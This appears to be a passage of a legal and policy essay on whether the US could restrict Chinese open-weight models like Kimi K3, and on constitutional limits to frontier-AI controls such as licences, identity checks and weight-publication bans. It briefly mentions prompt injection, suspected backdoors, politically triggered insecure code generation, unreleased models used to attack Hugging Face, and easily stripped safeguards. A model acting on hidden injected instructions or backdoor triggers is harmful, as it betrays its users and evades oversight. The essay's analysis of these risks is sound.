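Some politicians and officials have looked for ways to stop Americans from obtaining or using Chinese open-weight models, because the government cannot take a model offline once people have downloaded it. A single letter, by contrast, was enough to take two hosted Claude models offline. The proposed restrictions would directly affect people who run AI on their own computers.

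### Hawley's bill

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would ban the import of AI technology "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. TechInformed (2025) reported that it would prohibit individuals from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The criminal penalties would apply only to willful violations, but someone who broke the law by mistake could still face a civil penalty.

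The bill's definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "interact with humans". *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025), by two Berkeley researchers, points out that this covers all software. It adds that engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, which AI developers everywhere use, and that American companies would struggle to show they were not importing those contributions.

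But the import clause might not cover the downloads it was meant to stop. It forbids bringing Chinese AI into the country, but not keeping or copying it there. If R1 was already on an American server when the law took effect, someone in Ohio who downloaded it from that server might not be importing anything.

Hawley's stated reason for the bill also applies poorly to downloaded models. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he warned about "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI". Using DeepSeek's app does send the company data, but running a free downloaded model offline sends China neither money nor data. The bill-tracking site LegiList (2025) shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

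### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. K3 cost much less to use than comparable American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it came third on one general index of model quality and first in a ranking for building websites.

K3 revived ideas that officials had dropped a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models'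 security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials, who feared that regulation would slow innovation, stopped all these efforts, but some of those officials had since left the government.

Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would probably not cut off American access to its models, although Axios reports that it effectively would. The list restricts exports to a company, whereas people who download a model are receiving something from the company. Zhipu, which makes GLM 5.2, is already on the list, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that two major American coding platforms have integrated its models. Hugging Face also used GLM 5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July.

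Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes the public position the White House had settled on by 24 July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open-weight models and the ordinary use of distillation. But he accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the administration said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct.

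Moonshot denies the accusation. According to Just Security's essay against a ban, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out, and Fable 5 was offline for about half that time.

The people who download K3 did not copy Fable 5, even if Moonshot did. The same essay recommends that American companies take complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. That would probably not stop downloads, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power over imported articles does not cover digital files sent over the internet.

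Also on 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single provider. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but said defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They did not mention China or claim a constitutional right to publish or use models. Two days earlier, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies had addressed foreign models more directly. In a letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, they called a ban "a tax on intelligence".

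Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic can lose customers to cheaper models.

On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the commerce secretary to extend existing government restrictions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to ban all federal contractors from using them. Cotton (2026) did not ask for a ban on private use. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That estimate looks high, because Y Combinator's letter cites a survey in which only about half of responding founders used open-weight models from any country.

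### What the government did between August and December

On 8 September three security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. Their warning did not forbid anyone to use the companies' models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no general ban.

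On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order dated 24 July (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Agencies could ask for exceptions, and the order did not cover national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Private computers and personal use "remain untouched" (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

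China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and said it covered Chinese AI companies in general (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The order named only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

In November the administration restricted remote access to the advanced American chips that Chinese developers need (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). It also put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, on the Entity List, though Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). An earlier plan to list DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms stalled in June, when the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting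 DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of early December, the government appears to have adopted no rule against running a Chinese model at home.

### *Lamont* and foreign propaganda

The best precedent for someone who wants to download a Chinese model is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In 1963 the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review* as communist propaganda. The addressee, a pamphlet publisher named Corliss Lamont, sued instead of returning a card to request it, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him.

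Justice William O. Douglas objected that the statute required people to perform an official act before they could receive their mail. He expected it to deter public employees especially, since they might fear for their jobs if they requested material the government had labelled propaganda. Lamont could eventually have received his magazine by returning the card, so an outright ban would have been harder to defend.

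*Lamont* also answers the objection that Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, has no First Amendment rights. The Court protected the American who wanted to read the magazine and did not ask whether its Chinese publisher had any rights.

*Lamont* fits best if the government bans Chinese models because of their political answers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that even a locally run model carries Communist Party talking points, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, and says American government testers have found that this tendency grows with each new model. That is a good reason to warn users, but a ban on those grounds would target a viewpoint. The *Peking Review*, the publication at issue in *Lamont*, was also full of the party's views, and a court that accepted the case as the relevant precedent would almost certainly strike down the ban.

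The same essay proposes measuring a model's "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as part of a safety standard, and using the results to decide which models to restrict. A challenger could argue that this makes the entire standard a test of political opinion. The government could more easily defend a standard that tested only for security flaws.

*Lamont* may not extend to model weights, which, unlike the magazine in that case, mean nothing to a reader until a computer runs them. No court has decided whether weights count as speech. A downloader relying on *Lamont* would have to persuade a judge that obtaining the file is a way of receiving the information in the model's answers.

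### *TikTok* and foreign control

The government would rely on *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, in which it successfully defended the law on the app's Chinese ownership. It had argued that China could collect users' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the data collection argument and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that his colleagues had not relied on the manipulation argument, remarking that one person's covert manipulation of content is another's "editorial discretion".

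The reasoning in *TikTok* fits DeepSeek's own app closely. DHS says that the company's servers are in China and that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to them. But a downloaded model can run on a user's own computer without sending data elsewhere, and even *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favors restrictions, acknowledges that the data need not go to China. The concern about data collection that justified upholding the TikTok law therefore doesn't apply to models run this way.

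The TikTok law also let the company's owners comply by selling its American business. But under a rule like Hawley's, K3 would still be a model developed in China even if Moonshot sold itself to an American buyer.

The government could still use *TikTok* to argue for intermediate scrutiny, because some security concerns about Chinese models have nothing to do with the opinions the models express. American testers found the models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. Cotton warns that the models' makers may have built in backdoors, hidden weaknesses that they could later exploit. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported a finding that is harder to classify: DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

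*Lamont* is the closer precedent overall for downloaded weights, because it concerned a person who wanted to receive something from China at home and sent nothing back, except perhaps a card to his own government. *TikTok* may determine which test applies if the government's reason is security, but the Court called that decision narrow, and the government would need new evidence about a different risk.

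### Procurement rules

A government that refuses to buy DeepSeek's products is acting as a customer. DeepSeek has no right to sell to it, and civil servants have no general right to choose the software on their work computers. The DHS order rests on a 2018 procurement statute under which a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS decides for civilian agencies, while defence and intelligence officials decide for their own (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). Suppliers have limited recourse against such orders, but the orders do not bind the rest of the country.

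Cotton's ban on contractors' use of Chinese models would need a more careful scope. Cotton points out that defence companies write military software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent is based on Kimi. The government can easily justify controlling how contractors write that software, but it would find it harder to justify forbidding a company with one small federal contract to use Chinese models in its unrelated work. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use AIDS funding to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. A contractor could cite that case, but only if it first established that using a model involves speech.

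### Liability for hosting

Few individuals can run K3 at home. Even compressed to four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and an ordinary laptop has only a few dozen gigabytes of memory. People who want to use K3 privately would usually have to rent a machine or use an American company's hosted copy, so a rule about hosting would affect them much more than a ban on possession.

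The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would probably have ended most hosting, because no company can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights has no hidden flaw. The users' best precedent is *Smith v. California*, which concerned booksellers' liability for books they had never read. Like those booksellers, a cautious host would drop lawful material along with anything dangerous. A duty to test models and fix known problems would be easier to defend, and it could lead to more testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* found that only one major provider, Microsoft, had publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model specifically before hosting it.

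The Commerce Department could also use its supply-chain powers to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. It used them in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and the software had deep access to users' computers. In 2025 it restricted a whole category of products, Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. The Kaspersky comparison is weak for a downloaded model, since Moonshot has no access to the computers on which other people run it. The comparison is stronger if the model runs as an agent that can open files and run programs, and testers find a backdoor in it.

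### A ban on personal use

A ban on personal use would need the strongest justification. A hobbyist who asks a smaller Chinese model to translate recipes puts no government system at risk and has no customers to protect. A hobbyist who already has the file could also make an argument that a company could not, based on *Stanley*, the decision on films kept at home. To enforce the ban thoroughly, officials would have to examine what people keep on their own computers.

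The president would also struggle to impose such a ban through the emergency powers that officials discussed in July, because the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from those powers. Congress could pass a new statute, but if a court held that the First Amendment applied, the statute would have to satisfy it.

### How far open models trail

How much a ban could achieve depends partly on how soon open models match the best closed ones. Researchers usually express this lag in months. If the best open model scores 60 points on a test in December, and a closed model first scored 60 in September, the open model is three months behind.

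| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open models from mid-April, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 7 months, depending on the measure |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with the best publicly available closed models | About 3 months |

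Uren reports the British estimate and adds that K3 was a significant advance over the models it covered. The research group Epoch AI published its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated his estimate from scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

The estimates differ mainly because they concern different abilities. A model can be nearly as good as its rivals at writing and everyday programming but much worse at breaking into a network. K3 was near the top of the general rankings, but Axios reports that testers in a joint British and American government evaluation in July found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Raschka also left out models that the public cannot use, such as the unreleased one that helped to attack Hugging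 Face. The gap is wider if such models are counted.

A short lag between open and closed models can be an argument against a ban. If closed models already have nearly the same abilities, banning an open one keeps little from Americans who can pay for a subscription, but it limits people who want to run their own model. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, so switching from Kimi to Ergo would set them back roughly three months.

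The other reading is more worrying because an open model could match the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June only to trusted organisations. If a lag of six to seven months held, this would happen around the end of 2026, and anyone could remove the open model's safeguards. Uren expects open models to be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face before long. The lag may not hold, but hospitals that are counting on having years to repair their software are probably mistaken.

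### Whether a ban would work

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that a rule will reduce a real harm "in a direct and material way", in the words of a 1994 Supreme Court decision on cable television. If the harm is cyberattacks, a ban on personal use would do little, because attackers abroad could still download K3 and those in the United States could keep illegal copies. The ban would also deprive law-abiding defenders, such as the staff at Hugging Face, of the model, and that loss matters more the more imminent the danger is.

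Nobody can withdraw the copies of Chinese models that already exist, which *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives as a reason why a rush to ban them would fail. The signatories of the industry letter admit that modified versions are hard to trace. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. Someone could also rename a model's file or merge it with another model. A user might then break the law without knowing where the model came from, and anyone who wanted to hide its origin probably could.

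A restriction is more likely to work if its purpose is to keep insecure code out of important systems, because banks, hospitals and defence contractors have auditors and mostly obey the law. But the government can protect those systems by regulating the organisations that run them, so this purpose does not justify banning people from running the models at home.

Controls on developers are more promising than a ban if the goal is to slow the development of the next Chinese model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The November restrictions on access to chips apply before a model is published and leave Americans free to download existing models.

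Beijing could also cut off the supply of new models. Uren reports that the Chinese government is considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models, which are becoming more dangerous as they improve. Americans would then lose access to future versions of Kimi, whatever U.S. courts decided, but would keep their copies of K3.

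## Which frontier controls can be reconciled with these rights

A government that fears what a model can do has alternatives to cutting off every user, as the US did in June 2026, or banning all models from one country. Suppose a company has trained but not released a model called Tern. In tests on 50 replicas of a hospital's computer network, Tern shut down 35 without expert help. The best model already open to the public shut down 5. The company wants to sell access to a hosted version of Tern and publish the weights a few months later. Most customers would use the hosted version for ordinary programming.

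### Five controls on one model

| Control | Who bears the burden | Right at stake | Likely American test | Fit with the aim | Milder substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to test, secure and report | The developer | A right not to speak, for some reports | Lenient for factual reports | Good, even before release | Confidential reports of sensitive results |
| A licence before release | The developer, and users who must wait | Speaking, and receiving answers | Intermediate, or strict if the standard depends on content | Good if officials decide quickly | A notice period, after which the company may release unless a judge stops it |
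| Identity checks for attack functions | Users who need those functions | Receiving information, and anonymity | Intermediate for actions, possibly strict for text | Very good for a hosted model | Proof of defensive work without a name |
| A ban on publishing the weights | The developer, and people who would run or study the model | Speaking, if weights count as speech | Rational basis if they do not, otherwise probably intermediate | Good until an equal model is public | A delay with a fixed end |
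| A ban on possessing or running the model | Everyone with a copy | Privacy at home, receiving information, perhaps thought | Unsettled | Poor | Punishing attacks, and rules for companies that host models |

American courts would probably be most willing to uphold the duties on the developer, followed by the identity checks, the ban on publishing, the licence and the ban on possession. This prediction is based on cases about films, export rules and gun files. The middle of the ranking depends on whether courts treat weights as speech.

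### Duties on the developer

A law could require the company to test Tern, protect its weights from theft, fix the problems testers find and report serious incidents. These requirements could apply while Tern is still in the laboratory, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer of 2026 were still in testing.

The free-speech objections mostly concern the reports. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism, because that forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are much more lenient toward laws that make a company publish uncontroversial facts about its own product. "Tern shut down 35 of 50 test networks" is such a fact, but an essay on whether Tern's political answers are fair would not be.

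A duty to make Tern safer is a little harder to defend. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Training Tern to refuse hacking requests could likewise change its answers about politics or medicine, and critics might call that censorship. A legislature can reduce the problem by specifying the result, such as how many test networks Tern may shut down for an unknown user, and letting the company choose the method.

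### Identity checks for the riskiest functions

The company could let anyone use Tern for programming but verify a user's identity before Tern attacks a network or writes a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw). A hospital's security staff would have to register, but a student fixing a homework assignment would not.

Requiring a check before Tern runs an attack raises hardly any free-speech problem because it restricts an action. If the check were instead required before Tern explains an attack, it would single out a subject, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would have a better chance of defending that rule if it covered only working instructions, in line with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

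Some legitimate users would lose their anonymity. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program under a pseudonym has good reason to test it with Tern, but may have equally good reason not to upload a passport. An employer or a software foundation could vouch for such people, so that the provider learned only that the user does defensive work. However, an attacker could deceive the foundation, and the government might justify requiring users to give their names for access to the most destructive functions.

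The checks stop working once anyone can download the weights. A government that relies on them therefore has a reason to restrict publication too.

### Bans on publishing and possession

If the government bans the company from publishing Tern's weights, people can still use the hosted version, but they can't run the model privately or examine its internals. Under Judge Krause's test, the company would first have to show that the weights file communicates something. If it couldn't, the government would need only a rational basis for the ban.

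If the company succeeded, it would call the ban a prior restraint, and the government would cite *Corley*, which upheld a ban on posting DeCSS under intermediate scrutiny. The test results would help the government at first, because Tern can do something that public models mostly cannot. But once anyone can download a model that shuts down 34 of the 50 networks, the ban protects almost nobody. The ban should expire at that point, or on a fixed date unless the government produces new evidence.

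Researchers would lose more than most users. Nobel and colleagues argue that treating openness as all or nothing makes an outright ban seem realistic, and they want policymakers to consider each component of an AI system separately. For example, the company could publish Tern's training code and let outside researchers examine the weights under supervision.

If Tern's weights leaked, a ban on possessing them would matter, but it would face the same problems as a ban on running Chinese models at home, including the *Stanley* precedent and the need to search private computers. The government could get much of the benefit by forbidding cloud companies to run known copies of Tern for unverified customers. That would miss modified copies and people who own enough chips to run the model themselves, but it would not require searching homes.

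### What *Freedman* requires of a licence

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) began when Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed but convicted him anyway. The censors had no firm deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with them had to go to court himself. In one earlier case, clearing a film had taken six months.

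The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, specified time, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. The judge must rule promptly, and until then the censor may only preserve the status quo. Later decisions required clear standards for officials and relaxed the rules for permits that have nothing to do with content.

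A licence for Tern could fall on either side of that line. Counting how many networks Tern shuts down measures what it does, whereas reading its answers for forbidden information looks like a judgment about content. Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume a high level of First Amendment protection. A cautious licensing law would therefore contain four terms:

1. The government publishes its standards. It might say that a model may shut down no more than ten of fifty test networks for an unverified user. It can keep the actual test networks secret, so that developers don't train their models to pass.
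2. Officials decide within, say, 30 days. If they miss the deadline, the company may release the model.
3. A refusal comes with written reasons that identify the failed test and, where possible, a repair that would be enough.
4. The government goes to court to enforce a refusal and has to prove its case. A judge can examine secret evidence privately, but must rule within days.

The June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had none of these. The White House's later scheme for vetting new models also lacks the first. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, and Goryachev (2026) adds in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the threshold is classified. Participation is voluntary, so this is not a licensing system. But if officials made it compulsory in its present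 form, a developer who had not been shown the framework could not know what standard its model had to meet.

A notice period would be simpler. The company would send the government its test results and could release Tern after 30 days unless a judge intervened. Officials would have time to react, but the company wouldn't need their permission to release it.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

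The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The 22 July text includes many of the safeguards that Lutnick's letter lacked.

The secretary would begin by issuing a provisional order that explained the danger, set a timetable and listed the conditions for ending the suspension. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. It would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written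 findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings.

The bill is weakest on access to a court, because no judge could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before any judge had examined it. The only exception is for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A developer who accepted the statute but argued that a particular order violated the First Amendment might not qualify. *Freedman* would be a serious obstacle to the bill if courts decided that the First Amendment covers releasing a model.

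Users would get no hearing, because only the developer may ask for one. But they could benefit from another clause, which lets the secretary limit a suspension to particular people, purposes or channels. He could stop Tern's attacks on networks and still let everyone use it as a programming assistant. The bill does not make him start with the narrowest order, but he would have to lift any part not needed to address the danger.

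The emergency power would also be the only way the government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June letter, whose stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a secretary who preferred to use export law could give the same reason again.

### When a voluntary commitment becomes coercion

Procedural safeguards do little good if officials can get the same result through informal pressure. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, met executives from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that she offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had used her power over insurers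 to punish the NRA for its views.

Officials may still criticise a company or try to persuade it. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. No single factor decides the case, although power matters a great deal.

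On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

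The June order and Kessler's later remarks to Congress made clear that the government has power over these companies. The remaining factors suggest that the agreement is voluntary. The accord includes no penalty, a suggestion of future legislation is ordinary politics, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked for a slowdown two weeks earlier. The terms also do not specify what anyone must say or which model they must withhold, and *Vullo* forbids coercion aimed at speech, not pressure to hire an auditor.

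That could change if an official privately told Tern's developer to keep the weights secret or expect an export letter. If publishing the weights was speech, the threat would closely resemble Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's. If it was not, the developer would have to argue that the official had exceeded their statutory powers. Pressure to change Tern's political answers would be a clearer violation, and the developer's signature on the accord would not excuse it.

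When companies really do act voluntarily, users have no constitutional claim and must rely on other law, such as antitrust. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought a proposed class action over the companies' pledges to slow down, alleging that the companies violated antitrust law by coordinating.

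### Compute thresholds

Most frontier AI laws identify the models they cover partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because it exempts hobbyists and most academics.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
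| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, for "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | The developer may rebut it, and the Commission may designate smaller models |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and heavier still above $5 billion and $10 billion |

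A threshold raises the constitutional question of tailoring. A law that covers many harmless models burdens more expression than it needs to, while one that leaves out dangerous models achieves less and may lead a court to doubt that the government is really pursuing its stated aim. Both faults count heavily under strict scrutiny, although the Supreme Court has said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect.

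On 4 December 2026, Anthropic supplied evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, and some took considerably fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. His statement appears in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

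The largest models may still exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the statement covers "most" models and is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more. He adds that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not cover the new model.

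Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects it to affect his company more than most. That makes the proposal more credible than one that mainly burdened competitors. But a lower threshold would cover more harmless models, which is acceptable only if the duties it triggers are light. Requiring a developer to test a harmless model takes some time and money, whereas forbidding its release would deprive people of the model for no reason.

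The FRONTIER Act is poorly suited to more efficient training, because it lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Its emergency power also covers only frontier models. If Tern took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the secretary could not suspend it under the bill, even for shutting down hospital networks. The clause that bars the use of other powers would not apply to Tern either, so officials could use an export letter with none of the bill's safeguards.

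The same bill may also be too broad. It adds the compute used for any later modification to that of the original training run, so an academic who slightly retrained a very large open-weight model to let others repeat an experiment might have produced a new frontier model. The bill does not make clear whether she would count as its developer. If she did, she would have to publish a transparency report before posting the model, because that duty applies regardless of revenue, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day. A sentence exempting small modifications would fix this.

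Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree not to cross certain limits on loss until they understand their models better. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into networks.

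### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies to a model because of what it can do. Tern would meet one at 35 networks out of 50, however much computing power its developer had used. Such a rule fits the danger much better than a compute threshold does, so it is easier to defend as narrowly tailored.

The FRONTIER Act uses both compute and risk. It defines frontier models by compute, and it allows the emergency power to be used only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The contribution must take one of several forms, including helping to make a biological or cyber weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

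The bill excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, which stops officials from suspending a model for repeating a textbook. But the exclusion does not cover information available only from other AI models. Anthropic therefore could not have used it to support its June argument about weaker public models, although it might have argued that such help was already "publicly available" under another clause. Ignoring other models makes little sense if attackers can download them.

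An earlier House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, relied on transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development. Neither bill would require a licence for each release. Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September.

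Capability tests also have problems. Tern might shut down 20 networks with one set of tools and 35 with another, so the result depends partly on the tester. A developer also cannot know the result before training the model, which makes the rule hard to plan for. A law can also combine a precise test with a vague standard. The FRONTIER Act's independent assessors would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that, so it would be a poor standard for a licence.

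Regulators should use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide on anything more severe. The EU AI Act comes closer to this than the American laws, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP based on its capabilities or reach. California also took a useful step in September by creating frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, who could supply the test results.

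### The ranking under European law

The duties on Tern's developer would again pass the European proportionality test most easily. The AI Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Identity checks would probably still come next, though the government would have to be more careful about how the provider identifies people. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights sided with a newspaper that had refused to reveal who wrote comments on its website, because the Austrian courts had not weighed the value of anonymity. A system in which a foundation vouches for users would be much easier to defend than one that stores copies of their passports.

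Under European law, the licence would rank above the ban on publishing weights, reversing the American order. The ban ranks higher in the United States mainly because the company may fail to show that weights are speech. A European court would be more likely to accept that the ban interferes with the freedom to impart information and go straight to asking whether it is proportionate. The government would then have to explain why it needed a flat ban when it could license the release, delay it or let researchers study the weights. A licence with published standards and a quick appeal is the milder measure, and European law does not presume that prior restraints are invalid. A licence with a classified threshold would probably fail for lack of a clear legal basis, because nobody could consult the rule.

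The Court's judgment on *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, suggests when a ban on Tern's weights would have to end. British courts had stopped newspapers from printing the book's contents. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court accepted the ban for the period before the book came out in the United States, but held that keeping it afterwards violated Article 10 because the information was no longer secret. Similarly, a government could defend a ban on Tern's weights while no comparable model was public, but would struggle to once people could download an equally capable one.

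The ban on possession would still be the hardest control to reconcile with these rights. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and the home, so the government would have to justify searching homes as well as taking away the model. It might be able to justify both for a leaked model that could start an epidemic. For Tern, it would have to explain why prosecuting attackers and regulating cloud companies were not enough.
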